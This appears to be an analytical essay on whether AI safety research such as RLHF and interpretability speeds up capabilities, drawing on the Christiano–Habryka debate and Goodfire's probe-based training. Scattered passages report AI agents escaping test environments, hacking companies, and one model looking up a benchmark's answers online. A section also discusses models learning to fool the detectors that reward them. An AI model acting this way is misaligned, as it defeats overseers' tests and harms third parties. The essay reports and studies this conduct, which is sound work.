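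It works poorly when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or badly informed staff. The developer then looks for the cheapest way to satisfy them, which may not be the cheapest way to reduce risk. Outside assessors have to focus on what they can justify to their audience, and lawmakers have to choose specific, verifiable measures in advance. Redwood expects both situations to arise and thinks it plausible that this kind of pressure will matter more.

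Developers under such pressure have no general safety budget that capability gains could enlarge. Redwood recommends judging proposals by how much they reduce usefulness and by their political feasibility, including how easy they are to explain and check and which groups support them. A technique that slightly reduces usefulness but that a regulator can verify may therefore spread further than one that improves performance but whose safety benefit only specialists can see.

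## What developers adopted, and whether RLHF sped up AI

If the economic argument is right, developers adopt safety techniques sooner when those techniques are profitable. A separate claim is that profitable techniques also speed up AI progress overall. RLHF is the main evidence on both claims. Nearly every large developer now uses it, and it helped produce ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and which set off much of the commercial race in AI.

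### From safety teams to everyone

Researchers who worried about safety worked on RLHF for years before it made money. One of them, Paul Christiano, was at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. He expected that the simplest workable ways to align AI would involve training a model on people's judgments of its actions. He recalls that most machine learning researchers thought this impractical because human judgments were expensive to collect. The first experiments went surprisingly well.

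*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers then adopted the method. OpenAI applied it to language models in 2019, and later to summarising text, following instructions and answering questions with a web browser. In 2022 DeepMind used it for a chatbot called Sparrow, and Anthropic used it for early versions of Claude. Meta later used it for Llama 2, and Nvidia for Nemotron.

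Lambert, who built an RLHF team soon after ChatGPT's release, recalls that despite its success many companies doubted they needed the method and thought that imitating good answers was enough. Collecting human comparisons could cost between $100,000 and $1 million, which groups building open models couldn't afford. In May 2023 researchers published a simpler alternative, direct preference optimisation. Nobody built an influential model with it until that autumn, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. By Lambert's account, training on preferences has been a basic requirement for a good model since late 2023.

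RLHF was therefore used mostly by safety-minded teams for about five years, then spread through the industry in roughly one. This fits the claim that techniques spread faster when they benefit the developers who adopt them, but RLHF also had to become cheaper and simpler. Lambert adds that the companies that adopted it early came out ahead, though OpenAI and Anthropic had other advantages, including strong base models and experienced staff.

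Developers have also kept using RLHF while dropping parts of its original purpose. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, still ends with an RLHF stage. It takes its prompts from Anthropic's collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, but ignores the human preferences recorded there and uses an openly available reward model to score every answer. Training on the unfiltered prompts noticeably weakened other capabilities, especially coding. A developer who sees this result has a commercial reason to keep the algorithm but use less of the safety data.

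### Safeguards that cost something

Safeguards that make a model worse at something, or slow its developer down, have a different history. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps and to developers, and planned to publish the weights for anyone to download by 4 November. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and from the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, while keeping general coding skills, according to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

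| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed 9.5 of the 57.2 points the new model would have gained over the old one, about a sixth. That put it below DeepSeek's model instead of above it, consistent with Moonshot's stated aim of not extending the frontier of hacking ability with an open release. Most customers probably lost little, since K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

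Customers had little reason to ask for this, but governments did. In July, British and American government institutes had jointly tested the previous model, Kimi K3, and they described the test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The news site Forkast reported their finding that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Forkast also noted that users can quickly remove safeguards from a model they have downloaded, which is a good reason to remove the knowledge instead of training the model to refuse. In August, K3 escaped a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. The White House had accused Moonshot of using banned chips, and a week before the release China proposed export controls on AI hacking tools. Any of these events, or sincere concern, could explain the decision.

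The same release also improved factual accuracy, which customers want anyway. On Moonshot's test, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% to 8.3%.

Safeguards are often missing from models used inside the companies, where there are no customers. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said in a briefing that internal models had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that developers had not deployed safeguards on them. OpenAI has acknowledged that it deliberately left safeguards off during a test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during testing while running without the safety monitoring Anthropic uses on its public versions.

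Part of this is reasonable, because a tester can't measure how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But monitoring a model doesn't stop it from showing what it can do. A better explanation for the absence of monitoring is probably that it takes staff time and computing power, and outsiders can't tell whether it is switched on.

Some of the most expensive measures followed public incidents or government orders. OpenAI paused training in September 2026, for the second time in three months, after another of its agents escaped. Anthropic temporarily withdrew its Fable and Mythos models in June because the US government ordered it to, according to the trade site Verdict. OpenAI had also pledged 20% of computing power to its "Superalignment" team, but nobody was there to enforce the pledge. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a report that the team never received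 that share, and OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. Computing power that a safety team doesn't use can train the next model or serve paying customers.

These are only the cases that made the news, and costly precautions that companies take quietly are less likely to be reported. Still, the cases fit the pessimistic half of the economic argument. When a safeguard isn't profitable, developers tend to adopt it under government pressure or after a visible failure.

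### Christiano's defence of the research

Developers benefited from RLHF, which raises the question of whether AI would have advanced more slowly if safety researchers had never developed it. Christiano published a defence of the work in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release.

Christiano first argues that researchers need basic solutions before they can make progress on harder problems. A proposal to fix a future flaw in RLHF would have persuaded few people if nobody had built RLHF or seen the flaw. More ambitious schemes use the same components as RLHF. In "debate", for example, AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Developing RLHF also gave researchers practice in turning alignment theory into working systems. Christiano doesn't count all RLHF research as progress on alignment, and thinks each project should show that it addresses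 an important failure.

Christiano argued that RLHF made little difference to companies' revenue at the time, and that safety researchers' side effects should be a small part of total AI progress because they were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not the top ten. He estimated that this work sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over that period, perhaps bringing powerful AI forward by a few days. These estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days.

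Christiano accepts that this is in one sense a large effect for one person to have, but he considers the harm small. Little work on reducing AI risk was happening each week in 2018, so losing a week then mattered less than it would later.

### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that most of its success came from RLHF. Pressed for the reasoning, Habryka started from a guess that the world would invest $200–500 billion in AI in 2023. This included spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that investment varies by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation depends on how well products do:

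product-driven variation = 0.5 × 0.5 × ($200–500 billion) = $50–125 billion

An effect of $10 billion is 8–20% of that, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product so far.

Christiano had objected that the existence of OpenAI, the release of GPT-3, decisions at Google and many other causes also drove investment. If each received this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the variation they were supposed to explain. He later pointed out that this objection was flawed because, for independent causes, the squares of the effects add up, not the effects themselves. If investment typically deviates from its average by $100 billion, there is room for 100 causes worth $10 billion each, because 100 × 10² = 100².

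Another commenter thought the starting total was too high. If four large companies each spent $50 billion on AI, and each employee cost $900,000 in salary and equipment, each company would need about 55,000 people working on AI. Each has a staff of perhaps 100,000 to 200,000. A smaller total would reduce Habryka's $10 billion figure proportionally.

Christiano accepted the $10 billion figure once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment. Under that definition, it was an increase of 2–5%. If progress were proportional to spending, an increase of that size for one year would save 1 to 2.6 weeks. Christiano expected the increase to bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by less than a week if it lasted only a year, and by 1–2 weeks otherwise. AGI means AI that can do any intellectual work at least as well as people. Allowing for ChatGPT's other effects, he estimated that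 its release had brought AGI forward by 1–4 weeks.

Habryka thought the extra money did 3–5 times as much damage as average AI investment, because more of it would go directly toward AGI. Multiplying Christiano's 1–2 weeks by 3–5 gives 3–10 weeks. He reached 8–16 weeks by also allowing for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much fiercer.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
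| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | Accepts about $10 billion | About $10 billion |
| Effect of each extra dollar on AGI | No special multiplier | 3–5 times the average |
| Acceleration from ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Share of ChatGPT's impact due to RLHF | Small | At least half |

Every input is a guess, so the ranges look more precise than they are. The last row matters most for judging safety research. If RLHF accounts for half of Habryka's figure, its share is 4–8 weeks. Christiano thinks a chatbot trained without RLHF would have had nearly the same effect, which would make RLHF's share close to zero.

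### Whether imitation would have been enough

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI had sold one model trained to imitate good answers and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference between them. He thought ChatGPT succeeded for other reasons: it was a conversational assistant, anyone could easily try it, and the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3.

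Habryka replied that RLHF gives a developer finer control, including over what a model must not say. Offensive remarks had caused earlier chatbots to fail. A company deciding whether to launch a chatbot may care more about its worst answers than its average ones, and comparisons on ordinary requests reveal little about its worst answers.

John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, took a position between these in a May 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough. Several rounds, with people editing the model's own answers each time, could have come "pretty close", he said, but would have been "non-trivial". He also credited the chat format with making the model's behaviour more consistent, because raters had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave but found it hard to say what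 a helpful continuation of a text should look like. His account supports Christiano's view that conversation was important, but suggests that a substitute for RLHF would have taken extra work.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, looked like a natural experiment in doing without RLHF. Microsoft launched it in February 2023, using an early version of GPT-4. It told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it was in love with him and that he should leave his wife (Fortune, 2023). Habryka saw Sydney as the product a company gets from the next best alternative to RLHF, and called it economically unviable.

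This depends on how Microsoft trained it, which is disputed. Habryka relied on an outside writer's inference that Microsoft had only trained the model to imitate sample conversations, because it had neither OpenAI's feedback data nor time to collect its own. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* lends this some support, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had advised against launching without further training. But according to a later *New Yorker* article, told largely from Microsoft's side, the company did use RLHF, with hundreds of workers comparing pairs of answers. Microsoft may have done this work after the launch.

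Even if Sydney had no RLHF, something else may have caused its behaviour. A Microsoft executive blamed very long conversations, which could confuse the model, according to another Fortune report (2023). Sydney also searched the web as it talked, so it could read accounts of its own strange behaviour. Christiano thought Microsoft had done the imitation training badly. Sydney often repeated itself, while OpenAI's imitation-trained model and Google's chatbot LaMDA, which also had no RLHF, did not.

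Sydney was rude to a user in November 2022, three months before the launch, and Microsoft launched it anyway. The episode is therefore better evidence about haste than about the limits of imitation. "Unviable" also seems too strong, since Microsoft kept the chatbot online and improved it. But the episode suggests that a company in a race may skip even training that would improve its product.

### Whether others would have done it

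Christiano also argued that someone would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He thought Schulman's team would have done it or found something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. An RLHF team with no connection to Christiano's circle would be better evidence for his claim.

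The early history of RLHF offers little evidence of independent development. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. DeepMind's Sparrow had a less obvious link to OpenAI through Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's first large team for training language models on feedback before he moved to DeepMind and worked on Sparrow. Chatbots had more independent origins. Schulman mentions Google's LaMDA and the earlier Meena, though he describes them as better suited to playing characters than to practical work.

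Christiano thought that if ChatGPT hadn't drawn the public's attention to AI, the release of GPT-4 probably would have. If he is right, ChatGPT brought that attention forward by roughly 15 weeks at most, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Schulman says that GPT-4 had finished its main training in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out. However, the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 used the training methods that OpenAI had built for its instruction-following models, including RLHF. Without RLHF, GPT-4 would have been different and perhaps released later.

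Habryka also argued that some defenders of RLHF were inconsistent. They had justified the work by saying it probably wouldn't happen without them, so they couldn't dismiss its effect on capability by saying others would have done it anyway. Christiano replied that he had always expected RLHF to happen, and that doing it early let safety researchers start sooner on the next problem. This answers the charge, but the benefit then depends on what they did with the extra time. Christiano concedes that most of the follow-up work didn't succeed with GPT-3 and began to work only with later models. He had expected such methods to work on models about 100 times smaller than they turned out to need. This supports the objection that safety researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime, which he finds more compelling than the other objections.

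The AI safety company Conjecture criticized the whole line of reasoning. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues that markets find good ideas quickly only when many informed people compete to find them, and that few researchers were working at the frontier before ChatGPT. It cites chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to write out its reasoning), which users of the text game AI Dungeon knew about for years before it became widely known. Lambert's history supports Conjecture on this point, since many companies doubted RLHF even after ChatGPT showed that it worked.

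Conjecture adds that if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration, the total would be large. If 100 people each brought AGI forward by four days, it would arrive more than a year sooner. That is an upper estimate even using Christiano's figures, because few people had as much influence as he did.

A further argument, that a small early gain has large consequences when progress is exponential, needs more care. Suppose capability doubles every year and someone raises it by 2% today. The absolute gap between the two paths keeps growing, but the date at which capability reaches any given level moves by a constant amount:

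time saved = log₂(1.02) years ≈ 10 days

The early gain brings the dangerous level forward by 10 days, whether that level is two years away or twenty. The effect gets larger over time only if the gain also makes capability grow faster afterwards. If capability grew 1% faster from then on, a level ten doublings away would arrive 36 days sooner, and one twenty doublings away 72 days sooner. Conjecture's argument is therefore strongest if ChatGPT permanently drew more money and talent into AI, which Habryka also feared.

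### Whether delay stores up faster progress

Christiano's third defence concerns an "overhang", a gap between what existing technology could do and what people have got it to do. If nobody had used RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer. Investment would have grown more slowly at first, then jumped when they discovered their mistake. He would rather the first training run for a transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a developer already spending $10 billion has less room for a sudden increase. He thinks such effects cancel most of the benefit of holding RLHF back.

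Conjecture considers closing an overhang to be the same thing as advancing capability. When chain-of-thought prompting became widely known, developers began training models to do it, and the models became considerably more capable. For years, few people had known about the technique, which had slowed progress. Conjecture also points out that nobody can say in advance which of a model's capabilities are safe to bring out.

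Both effects can be real, and the net effect depends on how much of the earlier delay the later jump makes up. Suppose withholding a technique delays progress by eight weeks, and developers later recover six of them. AGI still arrives two weeks later than it otherwise would, but developers pass through the last stages before it more quickly. Christiano minds the faster pace because he expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones.

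Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write about nations racing to AGI, but their argument also applies here. If racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety. Much safety research consists of tests for danger, which are of little use if competition keeps a company from stopping when a model fails one.

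They acknowledge the opposing view, that alignment research advances mainly when researchers have better models to study or to use as assistants. They reply that this doesn't make up for the lost time, because researchers still make less progress at each level of capability. That holds if the number of safety researchers stays the same, but if commercial excitement more than doubled their number, they could get more done in half the time.

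Whether this counts for or against RLHF depends on which period became shorter. If the early advance only shortened the GPT-3 era, safety researchers lost some time with a weak model. If it started a race that also shortened the years just before AGI, they lost time that both Christiano and Conjecture would consider valuable. Habryka worried about the second case, and expected regulation to be harder with Google and Microsoft both committed to the race. Another commenter suggested regulation would be easier, since large companies sometimes welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and startling products can make the public want regulation.

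### Why the record can't decide

OpenAI released ChatGPT with RLHF, a better base model, a chat window and free access all at once, so no one can tell from investment figures how much credit each deserves. Later events don't help much either. Serious developers were training on human preferences by late 2023, but one would expect that whether the technique was as important as Habryka thought or as easy for others to adopt as Christiano thought.

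Habryka was willing to bet that Sydney would still fail far worse than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to repair it with more imitation training and no RLHF. But by March 2023 a Microsoft manager was describing Bing's models as both fine-tuned and trained with RLHF, so the bet's condition was never clearly met.

RLHF probably sped up the arrival of a good commercial chatbot by months at most, because Schulman's substitute was feasible and GPT-4 was nearly ready. Its effect on the arrival of AGI is harder to bound, since it depends on how much the resulting race changed later investment. OpenAI could have narrowed the uncertainty about the chatbot by giving some users a version of ChatGPT trained only by imitation and measuring how many came back. That experiment would not have shown how Google would have responded if OpenAI had released only that version.

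## Interpretability, automated research and the line between safety and capabilities work

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model. In 2023 safety researchers began to disagree about whether publishing it helps others build more capable systems, and at least one company now uses it to train models. Even so, it looks easier to keep apart from capabilities work than RLHF does, because it need not change the model. RLHF changes how a model behaves, so it was always likely to affect how well the model sells.

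Safety researchers wanted interpretability because tests of behaviour may not distinguish a model that follows its grader from one that does what its developers intend. If researchers could read the computation behind an answer, they might tell the two apart before the difference caused harm. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), an Anthropic paper, describes mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious version of this work, as an attempt to reverse engineer a model's detailed computations.

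The paper is about how a model picks up a pattern from its prompt. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. The model should predict C next, because C followed B last time. Most language models are transformers, which use units called attention heads to copy information from earlier words. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, two kinds of head work together to make this prediction. A head in an early layer marks each word with the word before it, so C is marked as coming after B. At the second B, an "induction head" in a later layer looks for a word with that mark, finds C and predicts it.

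In small models, researchers confirmed this by disabling the heads, which weakened the ability. For large models, the 2022 paper has only correlational evidence. The finding was still a rare explanation of a useful language model ability in terms of the model's parts, and designers of new models soon learned of it.

### The 2023 debate about publishing

The case for caution is that a machine is easier to improve when one understands it. An engineer who can see which part of a network is failing can fix that part instead of trying changes until one works. Trial and error becomes more expensive as the cost of training runs rises, which gives capabilities researchers more reason to look to interpretability for ideas. A striking interpretability paper may attract people to safety research, but it also reaches the much larger number of people who are paid to make models better. Their job may be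 easier than that of safety researchers, since one can often improve a network without fully understanding it.

Other researchers replied that few capability gains could be traced to interpretability research, and that most advances had come from broad ideas and a lot of tinkering. One challenged the other side to name a single state-of-the-art advance that interpretability had decisively influenced. Some interpretability methods make models worse, such as those that force a network into simpler, more separate parts.

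Secrecy would also have slowed the safety work. Interpretability needs academics, who have to publish, and software tools improve when thousands of people use them, report problems and fix them. One participant would rather have capabilities arrive six months early, with tools that let everyone look inside their models, than have the extra six months without those tools.

Interpretability's track record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because both sides of the debate could explain it. If interpretability had not yet helped capabilities, it had not done much for safety either, probably because it wasn't very good yet. Understanding a large model well enough to detect deception would probably also help researchers build a better one. A few major papers will probably account for most of interpretability's effect, so many harmless minor papers are little reassurance about the next major one.

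Several people proposed that researchers publish most work but first show the results most useful for capabilities to a small trusted group. Some also wanted a network of researchers at different organisations who would share freely and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities. One interpretability researcher thought that whether to publish mattered less than what to work on, and that anyone whose result would do harm once public should probably have worked on something else.

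### What Hyena took from interpretability

Critics of open publication usually gave the example of Hyena, a replacement for the attention heads in a transformer. Attention compares every pair of positions in a text, so doubling the length quadruples the work. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) instead used long convolutions, which blend each position with a weighted mix of earlier ones, and gates, which control what passes through depending on the text. The work then grows with the length L roughly as L × log₂ L instead of L². For a text of 65,536 tokens, that is about 1 million steps instead of 4.3 billion. In practice, Hyena ran about 100 times as fast as attention at that length, a smaller gain than the step counts suggest because it has other overhead and uses the hardware less efficiently.

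Poli and colleagues write in a post introducing the work that it "would not have been possible without" three bodies of research. Two are about long sequences and convolutions, and the third is "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers", including work on induction heads.

The paper drew on interpretability research in two ways. The research supplied some evidence that attention uses only a small part of its computation-heavy machinery on language, which made a substitute that needs less computation seem possible. It also supplied test problems. In one, the model reads "a, 1, b, e, 3, f, b" and has to answer "e", because e followed b earlier. Induction heads solve much the same problem. Poli and colleagues trained tiny two-layer models on such problems, which took minutes, and used the results to identify three properties of attention that a replacement should keep.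 The designs that did best on the small problems also did best at predicting ordinary text.

The citation therefore reflects a real influence. Tests that need little compute but predict the results of much larger experiments are valuable to anyone designing an architecture. But Poli and colleagues did not take apart a trained model, find an inefficiency and remove it, which is what people arguing for caution mostly feared. They also had another source for the idea, since the recall problem had already guided the design of H3, an earlier architecture that Hyena generalises.

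Hyena's capability gain was also modest at the sizes tested. At 355 million parameters, it matched a transformer at predicting text with about 20% less training computation, and all the language models in the paper have fewer than a billion parameters. The test problems may have had more influence than the architecture. *Mamba* (2023), which introduced a later rival to the transformer, also used the induction task and calls it "surprisingly predictive" of how well large models learn from their prompts. A Mamba model trained on sequences of 256 tokens solved the task on sequences of about a million.

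### Using interpretability to train models

People in the debate over Hyena worried that outsiders would use interpretability research to make models more capable. Goodfire, an interpretability company founded in 2024, includes changing models in its own research programme. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, compares current training to selective breeding and the company's plans to genetic engineering.

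McGrath's example is a set of mathematics solutions written in the voice of a pirate. A model that trains on them gets better at mathematics but also starts talking like a pirate, because training absorbs everything in the data. Interpretability tools can split each training update into labelled parts, such as "arithmetic" and "pirate speech". According to McGrath, simply deleting the pirate part fails because the model finds another way to learn what the data rewards. Goodfire instead wants methods that make the model "want" to learn the right thing. The essay presents this as a way both to align models and to get much more out of each training example and unit of computation, which would be a capability gain for anyone who used it.

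The first large demonstration, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), addressed hallucination. It used Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and marked which claims in the answers were false. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to imitate those judgments. One probe finds the claims in an answer and another estimates the chance that each is false. When that chance is high, the model must keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes score the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning uses that score as a reward.

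The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Training accounted for 10 of those percentage points, and retracting or correcting false claims accounted for another 13. The other 35 came from leaving the corrections in the answer while the model was still writing it, which led it to make fewer false claims in the rest. The system also wrote 32 versions of each correction and kept the best. The original model, monitored by the probes but not trained further, achieved slightly more than half of the full reduction.

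Even so, the probes caught only 56 of every 100 false claims the trained model made, and the model properly retracted or corrected about 32 of those 56.

The alignment tax was close to zero. On ten general tests, no score moved by more than a point except general knowledge, which fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The baseline was the same model just before the training, so this is a stricter comparison than the early ones for RLHF. The model made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after, so it wasn't just saying less. One weakness is that Gemini both supplied the training labels and judged the results, though the researchers checked many of its judgments by hand.

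The method is commercially appealing because it is cheap. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that paying Gemini to judge each correction would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much. A reward this cheap could make it worthwhile to train models for many other hard-to-grade qualities, including ones unrelated to safety.

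### Keeping the detector honest

The usual objection to this kind of training is that a model rewarded for satisfying a detector may learn to fool it, and the detector would then no longer work as an independent check.

Goodfire's main safeguard is to run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text. The new model can therefore earn a reward only by writing different text, not by rearranging its own internal activity. After 360 steps of training, the probes worked about as well on the new model's activity as on the copy's, which suggests that the new model had not learned to hide anything from them. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might change this.

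McGrath also proposes using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Tools used in training have to use little compute, while a developer can run a slow, thorough examination once before release. This would help less if both sets relied on the same assumption about how networks store concepts, because both could fail on a model that broke the assumption. The essay describes such solutions as hypothetical. McGrath and Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, agree in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on the most advanced models yet.

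A researcher outside the company has defended the general idea by pointing to human compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. The brain's reward system therefore responds to a belief, which is an internal state, and compassion doesn't usually fade with age. If evolution produced a stable way to tie reward to an internal state, AI developers might find one too. The same researcher thinks some ways of doing this would make matters worse, and that nobody has a good theory of which ones. The analogy is a reason to study the question, but it provides little evidence about Goodfire's particular method.

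### A debugger for hire

Goodfire also uses interpretability to find faults in training data. In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire examined preference training on Ai2's open model Olmo. The training had improved Olmo's general capabilities but made it more likely to help with harmful requests, for instance when they were presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the problem to individual examples in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one didn't. It also found changes nobody had thought to test for. For example, Olmo had become more likely to fulfil requests for fan fiction in which characters kill the fish in a pond by passing gas in it.

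The aim was to remove the harm and keep the capability gain. A developer that can do this gets a safer model and has less reason to give up the training that made the model more capable. The developer could also use the same tool to find examples that waste computation because they teach the model nothing.

Investors evidently expect customers for such tools. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* reports that the company raised $50 million from backers including Anthropic. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports that it raised another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. After OpenAI's agents caused security breaches in the summer of 2026, OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How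 AI ‘Thinks’*.

Goodfire reportedly declined, but in November it became one of four outside groups taking part in the assessments described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its task is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work and is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. Monitoring and alignment are safety work by most definitions, but debugging a training run could be safety or capabilities work, depending on the bug.

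### AI systems that do alignment research

The overlap is greater still for AI systems that do research themselves. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company later disbanded, aimed to build a system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a broader goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An agent that can form a hypothesis about a network, write the code to test it and interpret the result can use the same skills to study deception or training speed.

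Interpretability researchers already want such agents. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that networks are much easier to read than the field had thought. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cats and cars, which had seemed to prove that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata argues that the neuron responds to a V shape they share. If most neurons make sense in this way, researchers could examine networks directly and run experiments "at agentic scale" to check their explanations.

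Critics were less impressed. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. But if Cammarata is even partly right, the old reassurance that interpretability is too primitive to help capabilities becomes less convincing. The essay also describes a case where capabilities work helped interpretability. Engineers made changes to help image models learn better, and these unintentionally made nearly all the neurons in the last layer interpretable.

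A common fear about automated research is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. McGrath writes that Goodfire is not trying to cause this, and that its research agents are meant for scientific discovery and testing models. Some critics argue that studying whether a system keeps its values while improving itself requires building a system that improves itself, and that anyone could then use the same techniques without studying whether the system keeps its values.

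How much automated researchers improve safety depends on how developers divide the researchers' labour between safety and capabilities work. There is little public evidence about that division beyond the report that OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had pledged. Speeding up both kinds of work equally would preserve the existing balance, but there is reason to expect capabilities work to speed up more. Benchmarks can grade a capability gain automatically, while people often have to judge whether a safety result is sound. An AI researcher that has learned to please its grader will also get away with bad work more easily in safety research, where grading is harder.

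Suppose a developer spends 10% of its research effort on safety and 90% on capabilities. Agents then make capabilities research ten times as fast but safety research only four times as fast. For every unit of capabilities progress, the developer now gets 0.04 units of safety progress instead of 0.11. To restore the old ratio, it would have to raise safety's share, s, until:

4s / (10(1 − s)) = 10/90

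This more than doubles the share, to about 22%. Moving agents to other work is much easier than retraining staff, so a developer could make the change in a day, and could reverse it just as quickly when a competitor releases a better model.

### Four ways to draw the line

One can sort research by what the researcher intends, by the method, by the measured effect on models, or by what would have happened without the work. These tests often give different answers for the same project:

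| | Induction heads | Goodfire's hallucination training | Automated alignment research | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Safety | Safety, and a business | Safety | Safety |
| Method | Safety | Either | Either | Either |
| Measured effect | None to measure at the time | Safety | Not yet known | Mostly usefulness |
| What would have happened otherwise | Small capability gain | Unclear | Probably more safety | Disputed |

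Intent is the easiest test to apply, because researchers know their aims before they start. It is also the least informative, since it classifies all four the same way and anyone can claim good aims. A researcher's intent also doesn't determine how others use the work after publication. Poli and colleagues explain that they began Hyena because they "just want to know" whether anything besides attention would work, and the induction task was as useful to them as it was to people worried about deception.

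Research can be classified as safety or capabilities work by its method. Studying a network's circuits counts as safety research mostly by convention. Reinforcement learning belongs to both categories because nearly every developer uses it, and whether RLHF or Goodfire's version improves safety depends on what the reward measures. Research agents can be used for an even wider range of work.

To judge work by its measured effect, researchers score a model's safety and capability before and after a change, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. By this test, Goodfire's training counts as safety work, because it reduced false claims and hardly changed general scores. RLHF is a weaker case, because much of its gain was in usefulness, and whether its alignment tax is positive or negative depends on the baseline. But a study like the one on induction heads doesn't change a model. Its effect on capability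 appeared only later, in models that other people built, so anyone applying this test in 2022 would have found no effect.

The last test compares the world with the project to the world without it. Hyena's designers already had H3 and knew its recall problems, so something similar would probably have appeared anyway. For RLHF, estimates of the difference range from Christiano's, which is near zero, to Habryka's, which implies several weeks. Automated research does better on this test than on the test of method. If developers are going to build research agents regardless of what safety teams do, a team that uses some of those agents for alignment work adds more safety than capability. But nobody can observe the world without the project, so a researcher who wants to go ahead can always assume that somebody else would have done the work. Conjecture's objection to that excuse for RLHF applies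 equally to agents.

### Whether to draw it at all

Some researchers think it is a mistake to try to separate safety work from capabilities work. They see the purpose of interpretability as helping people steer AI systems, and the ability to steer a powerful system is itself a powerful capability. In their view, insisting on a clean separation would limit safety research to topics too narrow to matter. And if cautious people refuse every project that might advance capabilities, the fastest systems will come from teams that never expected trouble. One senior researcher also complained that beginners worry far too much about accidentally advancing capabilities, when their first project is unlikely to advance anything.

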